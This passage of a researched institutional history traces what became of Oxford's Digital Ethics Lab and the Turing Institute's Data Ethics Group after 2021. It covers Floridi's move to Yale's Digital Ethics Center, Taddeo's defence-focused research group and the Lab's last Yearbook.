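Leslie had studied political thought at Cambridge, taken a doctorate at Yale and taught at Yale, Harvard and Princeton. He also wrote the government's official 2019 guidance on using AI responsibly in the public sector. His biographies do not connect him with the Lab. The Group now had a chair who worked at the Turing itself, and Cowls was the only person known to remain in both bodies. If the handover took place in 2020, the Lab had up to eighteen months left, according to the OII's dates.

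By then the Group may already have had a smaller role than the one Floridi announced. The career history on LittleSis and the statistics regulator's table both give it a web address under the Turing's "interest groups". The career history dates from about 2019, so the Institute had classified the Group this way within two or three years of founding it. Interest groups exist "to share ideas and knowledge", according to the University of Bristol's *Alan Turing Interest Groups based in Bristol*, a much more modest role than driving a national institute's research agenda. A web address is weak evidence, though, and the Group could have kept its original duties under the new label.

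The regulator's table, from April 2021, is the latest dated evidence of the Group. Leslie has since used a different title. The AI Standards Hub and SXSW London's *David Leslie* both introduce him as the Turing's Director of Ethics and Responsible Innovation Research. The SXSW London biography is recent, since the festival was first held in 2025.

The Turing has also reorganised how it reviews projects. Under the Alan Turing Institute's *Turing Research Ethics (TREx) Policy* (2025), researchers fill in two forms, and administrators sort the applications by how much concern they are likely to raise. At least one reviewer reads each complete application before it goes to a panel of three to nine people. The most worrying cases go to the chief executive. Turing Fellows from universities may sit on the panel, but its chair must be an Institute employee, so a professor in Floridi's position could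 not lead it. The policy covers only this formal review and leaves other ethics work to other parts of the Institute, so it shows who now does the Ethics Advisory Group's old job but not what happened to the Data Ethics Group.

In 2025, under pressure from the government, the Institute turned towards defence and national security, the area of Taddeo's fellowship. An academic review has found it on the right trajectory after a turbulent period, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). The Data Ethics Group has most likely lapsed, perhaps without anyone formally closing it.

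## What became of the Lab and its members after 2021

The Lab's end is as hard to date as the Data Ethics Group's. The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) seems never to have announced it, and documents from the two years after June 2021 differ on the Lab's name and on whether Floridi still directed it.

### When the Lab ended

The earliest plausible date for the Lab's closure is June 2021, when Floridi's directorship ended, according to the Oxford Internet Institute (OII). The Lab could have continued without him, but there is no sign that anyone replaced him. His deputy, Taddeo, was the obvious successor, but her OII profile lists only one post that she took up there that year, the directorship of a doctoral programme, in October. Floridi stayed at the OII as a professor until July 2023, so he did not step down because he was leaving Oxford.

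The biography on Floridi's profile still calls him the Lab's director, but this is poor evidence that he remained director, because the biography lists a 2014 book among his most recent and mentions no honour after 2017. A research brochure that the Oxford Internet Institute (2021) appears to have put online in August 2021 also has a section on the Lab, but the institute could easily have written the brochure years earlier.

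Mökander and Ziosi's 2021 Yearbook, published in November 2022, is some evidence that the Lab continued after 2021, because the publisher's description refers to the contributors as members of the Lab in the present tense. But the volume covers 2021, and the Lab had a director for the first half of that year. The Yearbooks usually appeared well after the year in their titles, so the contributors may have been members when they wrote their chapters but not when the book was published.

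The group had a new name by June 2023. On 2 June, Springer published the e-book of *The 2022 Yearbook of the Digital Governance Research Group*, edited by Mazzi. The publisher's description places this group at the University of Oxford, and the editor's biography places it at the OII. Neither mentions the Lab, but Springer still published the book in the series "Digital Ethics Lab Yearbook", as the volume after Mökander and Ziosi's.

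Just over three weeks later, on 26 June, Floridi's Oxford college, Exeter, used the old name again. Its *Professor Luciano Floridi to lead Digital Ethics Center at Yale University* (2023) describes him as "currently" both a professor at the OII and director of the Digital Ethics Lab. The college had updated other parts of his biography, including an Italian honour from 2022, so its statement deserves some weight. But old titles stay on Oxford's websites for a long time. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Ethics and Philosophy of Information*, an undated introduction to the subject, still lists him in both posts years after he left.

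Most likely, the Lab formally ended in June 2021 and Floridi's group carried on at the OII, later calling itself the Digital Governance Research Group, until he left in July 2023. This is an inference, since no document describes the change, but it fits the OII's date and explains why a book by a group with a different name belongs to the Lab's series. It also makes Exeter College's wording an understandable mistake, because Floridi would still have been leading mostly the same people.

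Alternatively, the Lab may have lasted until Floridi's departure, and the OII's date may be wrong or record some administrative change. Exeter College's announcement and the present tense in the 2021 Yearbook both support this. But the OII is the better authority on its own posts, and a Lab that still existed in June 2023 would have had little reason to publish its annual volume under another name.

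The date of the new name is less certain than the date of the directorship. The name changed between the 2021 and 2022 volumes, which suggests a date around the start of 2022, but Springer could have made the change at any point before the 2022 volume went to press.

Nobody seems to have explained the new name either. The 2021 Yearbook stresses "hard governance", so the group may have put "governance" in its name to reflect how it saw its subject. The OII may equally have wanted a uniform naming style for its research groups.

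### The last Yearbook

The 2022 volume had 10 chapters and 166 pages, down from 16 chapters and 283 pages in the previous volume. It was also the first with a single editor, Francesca Mazzi. She was a postdoctoral researcher at Saïd Business School, Oxford's business school, and only a research associate of the group at the OII. Her doctorate was on whether inventors can patent what an AI system generates.

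Some of the book's chapters cover autonomous weapons, cyber weapons, digital sovereignty (the control of digital technology and infrastructure, often by a state), smart cities and vaccine passports. Others cover sociotechnical pragmatism, which is an approach to technology, and the use of AI to pursue the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Mazzi worked on AI and the goals at the business school, and Taddeo's subject was weapons. The book therefore seems to continue the Lab's habit of publishing whatever its members and associates were working on, although the new name sounds narrower.

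The description of the last Yearbook presents it as an overview of research areas "as defined by" the Digital Governance Research Group. Unlike the publisher's text for the previous volume, it does not state that every contributor belonged to the group. The last Yearbook is therefore good evidence that the group existed but weak evidence of who was in it.

### Floridi's Center at Yale

Floridi had agreed to leave Oxford before that volume appeared. *Floridi to Lead New Digital Ethics Center at Yale* (mjd.id.au, January 2023) reported that Yale had recruited him to set up and run a Digital Ethics Center and to teach cognitive science as a professor. He was to start in the 2023–24 academic year and keep his commitments at the University of Bologna, where he was also a professor.

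The Center's stated aim is nearly the same as the Lab's. The Oxford Internet Institute's *digital ethics lab* (2017) states that the Lab would identify the benefits of digital innovation, enhance its opportunities "as a force for good", and "avoid or mitigate its risks and shortcomings". Yale Daily News' *Yale establishes new Digital Ethics Center under Italian philosopher* quotes the Center's website, which gives the aim as finding and increasing the benefits of digital innovation "while mitigating their risks and shortcomings". The Center's version omits "force for good" and the possibility of avoiding a risk altogether, though this may only be an editing change. Both versions assume that innovation will go ahead and that ethics should improve it.

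Governance is more prominent than it was in 2017. Floridi described the Center's subject as the governance, ethical, legal and social implications of digital technologies, which he shortens to GELSI. Listing governance first is in keeping with his Oxford group, which had recently put the word in its name. Exeter College's announcement also includes the technologies' environmental effects.

Floridi talked to the student newspaper about what would count as success, and compared himself to a town dentist who tells people to floss before it is too late. He said the treatment is sometimes painful, as when a company has to "abandon an entire business strategy" or legislators have to accept that a law is out of date. The Lab's mission statement had left little room for such advice. The comparison also assumes that companies want the treatment, as patients want healthy teeth, but a company may be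 doing very well from the strategy it is supposed to give up.

The larger difference is that the Lab had been an informal group inside a department, while Floridi said the Center would be "an academic unit on its own" within Yale's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. He planned to hire a manager and several researchers, with and without doctorates. In its first year, according to Yale Daily News, the Center had a research team of five besides Floridi, three international fellows and two undergraduate assistants. Its first projects included work on the ethical and legal framework for chips that connect to the brain and on national control of digital infrastructure.

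This arrangement makes it easier to tell who belongs to the Center and who should get credit for its work. The Lab apparently had only one director, but a unit with its own staff can appoint another, so the Center may also last longer.

The Center also does more public teaching than the Lab is known to have done. In September 2024 it began ten weekly 75-minute workshops, led by Floridi and open to all Yale students and staff. A Yale programme on AI and national power co-sponsored them. The first was partly about levels of abstraction, the method behind Floridi and Taddeo's 2016 paper, according to Yale Daily News' *New workshop series on digital ethics sparks multidisciplinary interest* (2024). Attendees included a first-year student whose school data had been exposed in a breach and a visiting scholar from a law school centre on China. Floridi wanted to persuade them that they were living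 through a revolution comparable to the Industrial Revolution and could influence its direction.

The Center was still growing in 2026. Floridi's *several postdocs available at Yale's Digital Ethics Center* invited recent PhDs to apply by 1 March for posts doing independent research on technologies such as AI, robotics and social media, a range close to the Lab's. In September, the Argentine newspaper Perfil published an interview, *Luciano Floridi* (2026), which introduced him as the Center's director. Its headline quotes him as arguing that people should not try to hold AI back but should adopt it intelligently and critically, a view that would also have fitted the Lab's launch announcement.

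### What remained at Oxford

Taddeo stayed at the OII. In September 2023, two months after Floridi's departure, the university gave her the title of Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies. She leads a research group of the same name.

According to the Oxford Internet Institute, Taddeo's group studies a much narrower range of subjects than the Lab did, including autonomous weapons, AI in defence, cyber conflict, surveillance and neurotechnologies. The group draws on philosophy, law, political science and international relations, while the Lab also had members trained in formal logic and anthropology. It keeps the Lab's practical purpose, aiming to guide how people design, deploy and regulate digital systems. It also shares the Lab's general hopes for a just society and adds a goal from its own field, international stability.

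The narrower focus makes it easier for members of Taddeo's group to criticise each other's work. A student of cyber deterrence and a student of military AI face many of the same questions about responsibility and escalation, whereas members of the Lab often had little in common beyond their director, as the 2018 Yearbook showed. But privacy in medicine or fairness in lending no longer has an obvious place in the group, although Taddeo still invites doctoral proposals on healthcare and finance.

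Huw Roberts, one of the group's doctoral students, had already written papers with Floridi and Taddeo. He is also an associate fellow of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Lisa Klaassen is writing a doctorate on AI and national security. Another student, who used to work on AI and cyber policy for the Australian government, studies responses to disinformation. Most of the other members are research assistants. The institute also lists former assistants and a former master's student, so the group's membership is better documented than the Lab's was.

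In July 2025 the group advertised for two more researchers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Researcher* (2025) offered full-time contracts for seven months or until funding ended on 25 February 2026, whichever came first. Interviews were due on 4 August, so the contracts would have lasted less than seven months. The project was funded by Dstl, the Ministry of Defence laboratory that also supported Taddeo's fellowship at the Turing Institute. The researchers were to study what makes ethical rules for military AI work in practice.

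Such short contracts suit a project with a definite product, but they give a new researcher little time to develop an argument that the funder did not expect. Taddeo also sits on the ministry's ethics advisory panel, so, like Floridi with the technology companies, she advises an organisation that funds her group's research. Outsiders can see more about the funding than they could at the Lab, because the advertisement links a named funder to particular posts and a particular question. Taddeo's integrity statement lists her outside roles, including a seat on the board of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo since 2025, but not who funds her research.

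This group is best described as a continuation of Taddeo's part of the Lab's work. Taddeo, who was the Lab's deputy director, leads the group, and one of the Lab's frequent co-authors studies there. Taddeo also teaches a course called Digital Ethics and has continued to work with Floridi since his move. They edited *A Companion to Digital Ethics*, which Wiley published in 2025. The OII does not present the group as the Lab's successor, and neither the group's description nor Taddeo's profile mentions the Lab.

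Other research on ethics at the OII never depended on the Lab. In the project Governance of Emerging Technologies, Sandra Wachter and her colleagues study algorithmic bias, data protection and explainable AI. They combine law, ethics and machine learning to ask what the law requires, what would be ethically desirable and what engineers can build. These questions overlap heavily with the Lab's, so people in the department were still working on them after the Lab ended. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is a different body, with its own director and staff (Institute for Ethics in AI, *Institute team*).

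### The students after June 2021

The end of Floridi's directorship in June 2021 was probably less disruptive for the Lab's doctoral students than his departure for Yale in July 2023. In 2021, Cowls and Morley were both in the middle of their doctorates, and Floridi was still a professor in their department. Cowls finished in July 2023, and Morley's last months as Floridi's student overlapped with Floridi's first months at Yale.

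Tsamados's doctoral topic, human control of AI in cyber operations, is close to the work of Taddeo's current group. But of the Lab's former student authors, Roberts is the clearest link between it and that group.

Members also continued to publish together. Floridi and Cowls published a joint paper in 2024, when Floridi was already in the United States, though they may have written it at Oxford. But the group had always depended more on writing together than on any formal structure, and its members could keep doing that without the Lab.
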